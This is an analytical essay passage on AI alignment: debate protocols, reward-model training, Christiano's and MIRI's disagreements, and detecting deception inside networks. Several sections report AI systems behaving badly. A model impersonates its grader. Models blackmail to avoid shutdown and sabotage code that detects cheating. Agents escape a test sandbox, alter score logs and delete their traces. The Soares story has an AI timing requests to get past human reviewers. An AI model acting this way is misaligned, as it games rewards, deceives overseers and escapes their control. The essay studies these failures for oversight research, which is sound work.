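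This works only if the opponent can find the weak piece. Barnes's 2020 report on debate experiments described how a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can tell which is wrong. Suppose one debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but they can't tell which without factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The honest debater has to guess, most likely picks a range that contains no factor, and loses.

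Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It appeared in experiments without anyone designing it. It supports Yudkowsky's first challenge because every piece of the argument can look acceptable even when the whole is false.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest debater does not have to find the flaw. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn. A person checks the last sub-claim. The prover gets a higher score the further off the estimates were, provided it named the right direction.

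In the example with ten ranges, suppose that exactly one range contains a factor. The estimator can assign each claim a 90% probability of being true. The prover cannot find the factor either, so it cannot exploit the flaw and will probably choose a range with no factor, where the estimate was off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this strategy inside that range, the next error is at most 0.01.

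However, the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by assigning doubt to many of their parts, so the method requires arguments to be stable. If each sub-answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 100 of those 400 are mistaken, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 5% chance of error, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. By contrast, an argument with 100 steps that all have to be right has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error per step could make it worthless.

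For an argument with d levels of sub-claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that:

- an honest prover with a stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions;
- whatever strategy a prover uses, some estimator can hold its average earnings to (share of its answers that are right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a margin of error that the estimator can shrink by computing more, and its computation grows with 1/η². If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, the honest prover's reward is 1/4,096, so η has to be much smaller than that. The computation also grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so each level can have very few sub-claims. A version from July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, whose definition of stability did not support the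 proof.

The theorem is real progress on obfuscated arguments, because a dishonest prover does not win even when its argument is unstable and impossible to check. The guarantee for honest provers is narrower because it assumes that the prover can answer every sub-claim it puts forward, which is close to assuming that cognitive work can be broken into smaller tasks. If a model has learned something it cannot break into such claims, such as how to translate a sentence well, the protocol will reject its correct answers. This failure is safe, but developers would still face the loss of competitiveness that Christiano wanted to avoid.

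### What happens with real judges

Theory cannot settle whether a debate's judge will choose correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Each question paired a true statement with a false one, and about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the main experiment, each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other judges talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

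| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people who started out misinformed, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would have got by guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise was not statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant either. The mixed results for AI judges matter a good deal to amplification, because models would have to do most of the judging.

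*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a weaker AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, compared with letting the proposer argue unopposed, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no real difference. The critics there were hardly better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

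Five pairings is a small sample, but another result from the same study bears more directly on Yudkowsky's doubts about splitting up work. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent critique. This is good evidence for getting a second opinion, but not evidence that AI systems can narrow a hard question, step by step, to something a weak judge can settle. Debate has to do that when nobody can judge the whole answer.

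The gap in ability between overseer and system also matters. In a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues summarise, debate did best of four oversight games when the gap was fixed, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Amplification is meant to keep the gap small by strengthening the overseer in every round, but these experiments do not show whether it can.

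### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Yudkowsky predicted that a powerful search for approval would manipulate the agents who gave it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw this happen on a small scale at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

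In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted a solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver did not pick up the impersonation trick. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers:

share of the gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

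The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is more useful, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

Debate also gave the model a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, and they think critics will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage, so a further round of argument can help during training even though it added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. An adversary can therefore protect a weak judge against the manipulation Yudkowsky expected, but so far this has worked only on problems with definite answers and under rules that people adjusted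 by hand.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging, but the X-and-only-X problem is harder because a hidden side effect may not lower the score as wrong answers do. The Rubik's Cube program, for example, would have kept its full reward while sending its signals. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a similar gap in debate, where a debater can be honest and stay within the rules of its task while the transcript still discloses information it should not.

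## Training good behaviour into a system nobody understands

Amplification and debate produce judgements of what an AI system has done. These judgements improve the system only when developers use them to train its network, which does not require dividing the network into parts. Developers score whole answers and adjust all the weights together. If this reliably produced systems with the right goals, alignment would not need decomposition.

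### How feedback changes a network

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made ChatGPT possible. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, called a reward model, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will prefer:

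chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%.

The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. The language model writes new answers, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. In its simplest form, the rule for each weight is:

new weight = old weight + step size × (score − average score) × slope

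Here the slope is that of the logarithm of the answer's probability, and it measures how much more likely the answer would become if the weight went up a little. If the weight is 0.50, the step size is 0.01, the slope is 0.2, and the answer scores 3 when the average is 1, the new weight is 0.504. An answer with a below-average score moves the weight the other way. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because otherwise the model may learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly.

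The rule does not distinguish between goals and abilities. It changes whatever will make a well-scored answer more likely, whether that is a fact about chemistry, a polite habit or a wish to please. The network does not normally receive its score as input. The training program uses the score to set the size and direction of each change, and there is usually no score when people use the finished model.

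Developers can correct behaviour they cannot explain. In Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares points out that when ordinary software misbehaves, its makers can usually find the faulty code, but that nobody could find a line that made a chatbot threaten a reporter. Developers can instead give threats a low score during training. This may remove the cause of the threats, or it may only stop the model from making them in situations like those in training.

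### Evolution and breeding

MIRI's researchers often illustrate the danger with evolution. For an enormous number of generations, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. But the people it produced mostly want other things, such as sex, good food and company. For most of history, those wants led to children anyway. Then people invented contraception and could have sex without having children. On this analogy, an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting things that went along with being helpful in training, and would stop being helpful once it had a better way to get them.

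Christiano considers the analogy with evolution fairly weak, because developers can shape training deliberately, whereas evolution had no plan. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these people kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

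A MIRI staff member, speaking only for themselves, replied with the example of a tiger's fur. Deer and other prey can hardly tell orange from green, so selection gave tigers bright orange fur that is hard for deer to see but conspicuous to anyone with human colour vision. Breeders also get results they did not ask for, such as pugs that struggle to breathe, even though they start from an animal they know well. AI developers know much less about the systems they train, and select only on what their tests can detect.

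One of MIRI's critics accepted that AI was very dangerous but thought this reply left out an important part of the problem. The critic argued that although many different networks would pass any given test, gradient descent strongly favours simple functions, so a pessimist has to explain why the simplest network that passes would have bad goals. The critic added that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and that nobody could breed a dog to speak English that way. The staff member agreed that the preference for simplicity was real but thought it too weak to rely on.

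Still, neither thought developers knew which training data would produce the right goals. Christiano's analogy also assumes careful breeders selecting for friendliness, and current training does not meet those conditions. A company that rewards an AI for passing coding tests while racing its competitors is mostly selecting for something else.

### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of doom at about 5%, argued in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that evolution provides roughly no evidence about how hard alignment is. His reason is that evolution changes the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and decides which experiences feel rewarding. It does not write values into the connections between brain cells, because those form during each person's life. In his analogy, the genome corresponds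 to an AI's training code, and the brain's connections correspond to the AI's weights, which gradient descent changes directly.

Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them value it. Pope compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport by choosing the shape of the fuselage before take-off. By contrast, an AI that has read much of what people have written will have some concept of human values while developers are still training it.

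Pope explains people's liking for ice cream in the same way. MIRI says that evolution trained people to eat gazelles and honey, and that they behaved differently when they met something new. Pope replies that nobody who likes ice cream was trained on gazelles. Modern people eat ice cream, their brains reward them for it, and they want more, which is how learning normally works. Ancestral and modern people are different learners with different experiences, so the difference in what they eat is little evidence of how one trained system will behave in a new situation. Pope concludes that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions.

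This is a strong objection to the analogy, but it does not show that training is safe. Pope acknowledges that the advice is hard to follow, because developers often use reward models whose exact behaviour they do not know. If a judge can be fooled, training rewards fooling it as well as doing good work. Kenton and colleagues found this when their model learned to impersonate its grader.

Pope prefers to compare training to how a person forms values while growing up. The MIRI staff member observed that many children learn to look obedient and avoid punishment, then live by quite different values when they leave home. Pope could answer that most people, including the disobedient ones, still end up with recognisably human values. But people share a biology that AI systems do not, and it is unclear how much of the similarity in people's values comes from that.

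### Whether a system wants its reward

In a discussion below Christiano's essay on prosaic AI, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, wrote that "reward is not the optimization target". In Turner's view, reward changes how an agent thinks, but the agent need not care about it or even have a concept of it. Turner suggested, as a question, that wisely chosen rewards should therefore produce a mind that carries out human wishes.

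Christiano agreed that training on a reward produces a system that gets a lot of reward in situations like those in training, though not necessarily one that is trying to get it. But he did not think anyone knew how to choose rewards that would produce the right kind of mind. He saw a huge gap between saying that rewards affect an agent's thinking unpredictably and having a way to use rewards to carry out human wishes. Turner had taken Christiano's essay to mean that no such way could be found in practice, and agreed with the weaker claim that nobody had one yet.

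So they differed less than the slogan suggests. A coding model that earns high scores may have learned to write code that works, to do whatever makes the tests pass, or to seek the high scores themselves. All three could have the same record in training. If the model later gets access to the file where its scores are kept, it has a reason to change the file if it learned to seek high scores, but not if it learned to write working code. Turner's point rules out assuming the worst of these, but developers cannot use it to work out which one they have.

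Pope argues similarly that training makes language models very good at predicting text, but they do not seem to want to predict it. A model that can influence its future training data does not simply choose the text that is easiest to predict, just as water runs downhill but does not dig the lake bed deeper to get lower. This is good evidence about models that have mainly learned to imitate, but weaker evidence about agents that have spent much of their training working towards high scores, because an agent that plans how to get high scores may well do better than one that does not.

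### Teaching reasons

The best recent evidence that developers can train good behaviour into an opaque model comes from Anthropic. In an earlier study using fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem in Claude 4 mainly to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and had not taught the model how to behave when it could use tools and act on its own.

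Researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each version misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The sizes of these sets are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
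| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprising because every example in that set showed an AI refusing to misbehave in a situation much like the test. To get the better examples, the researchers instructed a model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, then removed the instruction before training on its answers. Although the AI in the advice set only advised a person facing a dilemma, that set worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to better results on a broader test of misbehaviour.

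Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. That is plausible, but their experiments do not fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the advice's quality. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the unrewritten advice did very little.

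In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have undone it.

Some evidence suggests that this training shapes a character more than it shapes everything the network can do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution still gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

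The same work shows how a good test result can mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the test, and its blackmail rate on the test was close to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models. The training had mostly stopped the test from revealing the problem. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

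### How far training spreads

Progress on the blackmail test did not eliminate every failure of this kind. Anthropic has published case studies from a wider range of simulated workplaces, in which agents altered records or hid a code change.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result for a method similar to Anthropic's. Midtraining means training on extra documents after a model has learned to predict text but before it learns to work as an assistant. OpenAI gave a model documents about badly behaved AIs, which made it behave worse on questions close to the documents. This effect tended to disappear after the model was later trained in reasoning. Whether the documents described good or bad AIs made no substantial difference on realistic tests with chats and agents. The two results do not contradict each other, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different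 models, documents and later training. They do suggest that the method is sensitive to details nobody fully understands.

Jan Betley and colleagues found in a 2025 paper, mentioned in IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip*, that training a model on a narrow, unsafe task can cause it to misbehave on unrelated ones. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an AI wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a class about security, although the code was the same.

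Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where these tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. If the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour went away.

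One could take these results as bad news for alignment, since a few thousand bad examples, or some badly designed tasks that reward cheating, can make a model behave worse in general. Companies train models on many kinds of tasks and cannot expect all of them to be free of such mistakes.

But the results also count against the idea that training produces more or less random goals. The damage depended on what the examples implied about the AI in them. Code with a hidden flaw suggests an AI willing to harm its users, unless the code is for a security class. The models seem to have learned something general about good and bad conduct, and training can also move them toward the good, as it did with the advice. Researchers have linked some of these changes to particular directions in a network's activations.

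Alignment by training looks more feasible because behaviour can spread beyond the situations it was trained in, and developers can never cover every situation. The greater problem is that they cannot yet predict which behaviour will spread. Claude 4's chat training did not carry over well to tool use, and OpenAI's documents had little effect where it mattered. A model that has learned to act like a good character also does not necessarily have good goals.

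### Rewarding persuasion

Training for approval can make models less honest even when they are instructed to be honest. In a study described in IBM's article, Batu El and colleagues at Stanford had pairs of language models compete to win over an audience simulated by GPT-4o mini, then trained the models on the winning texts.

| Task | Gain in success | Change in false or misleading content |
|---|---|---|
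| Selling products | 6.3% higher sales performance | 14% more deceptive claims |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. But the training favoured whatever won, and the audience did not reliably punish falsehoods. The experiment is artificial, since one language model played all the customers and voters. Still, it shows that a small gain in the score can come with a large loss in something the score does not measure.

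### What Christiano thinks now

In the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano argued that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, according to a summary published with the lectures. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports his explanation that developers keep the models that learn to maximise their scores. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more carefully.

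An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model earns 1 point if the grader accepts its work, gets nothing if it fails honestly, and loses 1 point if the grader catches it cheating. An honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time. The grader catches obvious cheating 90% of the time and subtle cheating 10% of the time.

honest attempt: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

obvious cheating: (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × −1) = −0.8

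subtle cheating: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = 0.8

The penalty works against obvious cheating, but subtle cheating still scores twice as much as honest work on average. For honest work to score higher, the grader would have to catch more than 30% of the subtle cheating. The outcome also depends on what the model tries, because training can't reinforce the subtle method if the model stops cheating before finding it. The same penalty can therefore work well on one model and backfire on another.

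Christiano's main example was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to MeteoWeb, the agents escaped their isolated environment through a flaw in how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, handled a type of file. They reached the computers running their evaluation and changed the logs to raise their scores. About 700 agents took part, and many deleted the traces of what they had done.

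This looks more like wanting a high score than most earlier examples did, because changing a recorded score does nothing to finish the task. Under Turner's distinction, a milder explanation is still possible, which is that training had strengthened a general habit of finding some way to pass. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control.

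His estimates of the danger have risen. Stiripesurse.ro's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine* reports that he once told the Bankless podcast there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died. In Toronto he said that if people developed AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the second is for a reckless approach that he hopes people will avoid. But he also said the risk would remain exceptionally high with realistic policies, and that it was high within the next three years.

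In an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in November 2026, Christiano said his most obvious mistake was expecting things to move much more slowly than they had. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano's essay from that year gives this some support, since the automated company in it also pursued a score, its profit, at the expense of what its owners wanted.

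Christiano had never expected human feedback to be enough. Before the lectures, he told BetaKit that it "will probably break down at some point". *Returning to ARC*, a post about the Alignment Research Center's work, says that methods that monitor systems or change the incentives in training might fail once people could neither recognise malicious behaviour, even when it was pointed out, nor trust the AI advising them. Different methods might well all fail at about the same time, so a developer who uses several together may have much less protection than it seems.

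Christiano and MIRI now agree that present methods could soon lead to an AI takeover and that developers should slow down, but they expect trained systems to have somewhat different goals. MIRI's Soares expects them to care about strange things that happened to correlate with their training signal, while Christiano expects them to care about the signal itself, or something close to it. A system that wants high scores should work well as long as people control the scoring and can judge the work. It becomes dangerous when it can take over the scoring or prevent people from correcting it. If Soares is right, better scoring might only teach a system to hide its aims until it no longer needs to.

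A system with strange goals is hard to tell apart from one with the intended goals by looking from outside, because it would also try to score well if that helped it avoid being retrained. Mowshowitz also lists less alarming possibilities, such as an AI that gets its reward and then stops seeking more control, or one that decides a takeover is not worth the risk.

They also disagree about whether training can be repaired. Christiano called the existing fixes promising but partial. In September 2026, after joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, he wrote that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it "without more robust alignment", as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. That leaves open the possibility of more robust methods, and he wants developers to use a slowdown to work on them and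 on security. MIRI's leaders do not expect alignment research on today's kind of AI to succeed in time. Christiano is not very hopeful about his own research either. The Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely, and he told BetaKit that its chance of success was closer to 10% than to 50%.

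## Whether beliefs and deception have a location inside a network

If developers could find the parts of a system's network that hold its beliefs or make it deceive people, they could tell a system with the intended goals from one with strange goals. Many plans for safe AI assume that such parts exist. But deception may not correspond to any part of a network, even one that otherwise divides cleanly into parts.

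### An AI that could not think about deceiving

Soares made the best-known argument for this in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He was answering researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that simply training AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. He used a story to show how that could fail.

An AI is designing a microbe with a diamond-like shell and sends experiments to a biology laboratory run by people. Its training has given it an internal mechanism that shuts down any thought resembling the start of a deception. While preparing an unusually long list of instructions, it works out that long lists lead to long delays. The delays happen because the operators stop to read long lists and often reject them, but the AI doesn't remember the rejections. It therefore estimates a more than 1% chance that this list will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

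The mechanism blocks the AI from reasoning about how to avoid review, but not from working out which instructions cause delays, since that is ordinary problem-solving. When its work on this keeps breaking off, the AI uses a method that has helped with other problems and translates the situation into a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links. Some points stand for the operators, and the weights show how carefully each one tends to check. A search through the graph shows that the AI can get its instructions past the reviewers by waiting for a certain weekday and sending about a dozen short requests first. The mechanism does not react, because it has never had to work on graphs, and making it react to them might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

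Soares called the story fanciful and far too specific. His argument does not need the details:

1. Deceiving the operators would sometimes help the AI reach its goals. This is a fact about the world, not a property of the AI's thoughts.
2. A capable AI has general methods for discovering useful facts and acting on them, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in another form.
3. Training against deception suppresses the kinds of thought that developers, or a mechanism inside the network, can recognise as deceptive.
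4. The AI can combine its general methods in new ways, and some combinations will gain the benefits of deception without any recognisable deceptive thought.
5. Developers cannot suppress the general methods without crippling the AI.
6. An AI trained like this will therefore probably start to deceive people as it becomes more capable.

If this is right, a deceptive network need not have a deceptive part, because developers wanted it to have every method it used.

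Soares saw two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could make the first premise false by building an AI whose goals would not benefit from deception. Or they could make sure the AI never combined its thoughts in the wrong way, but he thought this would require a far deeper understanding of its mind than anyone had.

The fourth premise is the hardest to assess, because it depends on how much the mechanism can recognise. Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's, asked why the AI's easiest way around the block would be as elaborate as a graph rather than something far more mundane. Soares thought the question fair but left it open. The answer matters because developers are more likely to foresee a mundane workaround.

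### Training the motive

Some readers thought the story was unfair to the AI's developers. One pointed out that the AI used all its intelligence to solve the laboratory problem and none to be honest. If it had also wanted to be honest, and still wanted this after thinking it over, it would have searched its own plans for subtle ways they might mislead people. Another reader imagined people running a business who refuse to break certain rules. If a colleague proposed turning their problem into a graph and hiring contractors to carry out whatever steps a search found, somebody would object that this just got around the rules.

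A sceptic expected the AI's wish to finish its work to override its wish to be honest. The reply was that an agent can have two competing aims without wanting to get rid of either. Suppose it maximises log(A) + log(B), which is the same as maximising A × B, where A is its progress on the work and B is its honesty. If it has ten units of effort and each adds one unit to A or B, an even split scores 5 × 5 = 25, a nine-to-one split scores 9, and giving up honesty completely scores 0.

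The example shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training would produce one. The reader who gave it doubted the obvious method of rewarding honest motives and punishing deceptive ones, partly because punishing an AI for deceiving people looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. The sceptic thought punishment would produce only a set of aversions, which a capable AI would treat as obstacles. Deception also has no sharp definition, and a slightly wrong idea of it leaves gaps that a capable AI could exploit. Somebody pointed out that models have learned to write poetry, which has no sharp definition either, but a slightly wrong idea of poetry is harmless.

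An AI that really cared about honesty would be an example of Soares's first way out, so the readers' proposal does not contradict him. But the proposal requires training a chosen goal into a system, which is the alignment problem itself. Anthropic's success with ethical advice is some evidence that training can affect motives as well as flinches, though it does not show that those motives would persist in a much more capable system with a lot to gain from deceiving people.

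### How a network could hold an intention

In 2025, Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith examined the assumption behind most proposed deception detectors. People describe AI systems in terms of what they believe, want and intend, but can also describe the algorithms the networks run. A detector built from knowledge of a network's workings has to connect these two kinds of description, and Angelou and Smith thought the connection could take several forms:

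- **Simple correspondence.** One quantity in the network matches the intention. For example, researchers have found a direction in models' activations that makes them refuse requests, so a reading along that direction can stand in for the statement that a model has decided to refuse.
- **Overlapping or redundant representation.** A network might represent the same fact in three slightly different ways and use one or another depending on how somebody phrases a question. A detector that reads only one of them will miss some cases.
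- **Irreducible emergence.** The intention might arise from the whole computation, with no description much shorter than the computation itself. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, patterns called gliders travel across the grid although none of the rules mentions them.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a chess example of emergence in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it can attack. A program that searches through possible moves may do this so often that its opponents learn to expect it, even though the attacks come out of the search and nothing in the program represents them. Smith and colleagues do not find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but the example shows that a system can have a regular pattern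 of behaviour without having a separate part for it.

The example is also a problem for MIRI, which used this kind of search as its model of a design that people understand. People can trace every move that a minimax program makes, but its habit of making discovered attacks isn't located anywhere in the code. Principled AI could therefore also have dangerous habits with no location, although its designers could at least trace the reasoning behind each decision.

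One critic thought Angelou and Smith went too far in suggesting that looking for an algorithmic counterpart of deception might be a mistake in principle. The critic argued that even if an intention involves much of a network, narrowing it down to half would be useful. Smith answered that they hardly disagreed. Simple correspondences might well exist for some intentions, Smith said, but a surprising number of research plans rested on just the hope that deception would be one of them. Angelou added that even if every intention had such a correspondence, researchers might not find them before AI systems could deceive people successfully.

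The critic also suggested comparing what a model says with the facts stored inside it. Smith doubted that this would work for every kind of statement. A model may well store the fact that Paris is in France, but whether it stores anything as definite about a particular program's security flaws is less clear. A model could also tell people what they want to hear without representing whether those statements are true.

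### The guarded diamond

Christiano's version of the problem does not require locating deception. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It chooses the plan whose predicted video people rate most highly, so it might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The people watching might not notice, but the network could hardly have predicted the video without working out what would happen to the diamond.

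Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter that uses the network's knowledge to indicate whether the diamond is still there. The question is only about the diamond, so nobody has to define lying or determine what the AI intends.

Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people can judge, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault. A good reporter would be a "direct translator". If the network represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. But training might instead produce a "human simulator", which reports what a person would believe.

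| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

If training includes only cases like the top two, both reporters get the same loss, and nobody knows which one gradient descent will find. If people mislabel 1% of the training cases, the simulator gets a perfect score by copying the mistakes, while the translator is marked wrong on that 1%.

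One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the network's internal state, since the simulator needs only the actions and the video. The Alignment Research Center found that the simulator could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers would then change with the network's state without revealing what the network had inferred.

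### Soares's objection

Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that this approach ignores the main danger. He expects that AI will at some point quickly become much more capable across many fields, and that its good behaviour will not carry over. Most of humanity's gains in knowledge accumulated through culture rather than genes, and an AI's gains might likewise come from something other than gradient descent. In that case, developers could not quickly train away whatever the reporter revealed.

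The AI might also develop concepts that the reporter couldn't read. Soares compares this to scientists scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution. They might understand vision very well, then be lost when one species started thinking about topology. A reporter that could read the new concepts would have to be very capable itself, and somebody would have to make sure it was honest.

Christiano replied that this was too vague to help him find the flaw. He had considered several other ways for an AI to gain abilities, such as running its own internal search or inventing new algorithms. Some posed real problems, but none seemed to defeat the approach. He also rejected the idea that the reporter would have to decode an alien mind from outside. The reporter would change along with the network, so after each small training step, developers would only have to adapt it to a slightly different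 network. He asked for an example of a computation for which this would fail. Another participant objected that stating the problem concretely might be the hard part.

Christiano's request is reasonable, since researchers cannot do much with an objection that applies equally to every proposal. But his step-by-step argument has to start from a good reporter, which nobody has. It also covers only changes made by training, so it does not answer Soares's worry about an AI that forms new concepts while it is working. Soares later wrote that a solution for the worst case would teach people something about deep deceptiveness, although he thought making an AI care about reporting honestly was harder.

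### What probes detect

Most attempts to find deception inside real models use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. One way to make a probe is to average the activations for known lies and for known honest answers, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) for lies and (1, 0) for honest answers. The direction is (2, 1). A new answer with activations (2.5, 0.5) scores:

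(2 × 2.5) + (1 × 0.5) = 5.5

The average lie scores 7 and the average honest answer 2, so a probe with its threshold halfway between them, at 4.5, would flag the new answer as a lie.

Researchers need examples that are definitely deceptive to test a probe, and such examples are hard to get. Smith and colleagues distinguish strategic deception, such as a poker player's bluff, from a conditioned response. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything, and a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A probe that flags these cases may not be detecting strategic deception.

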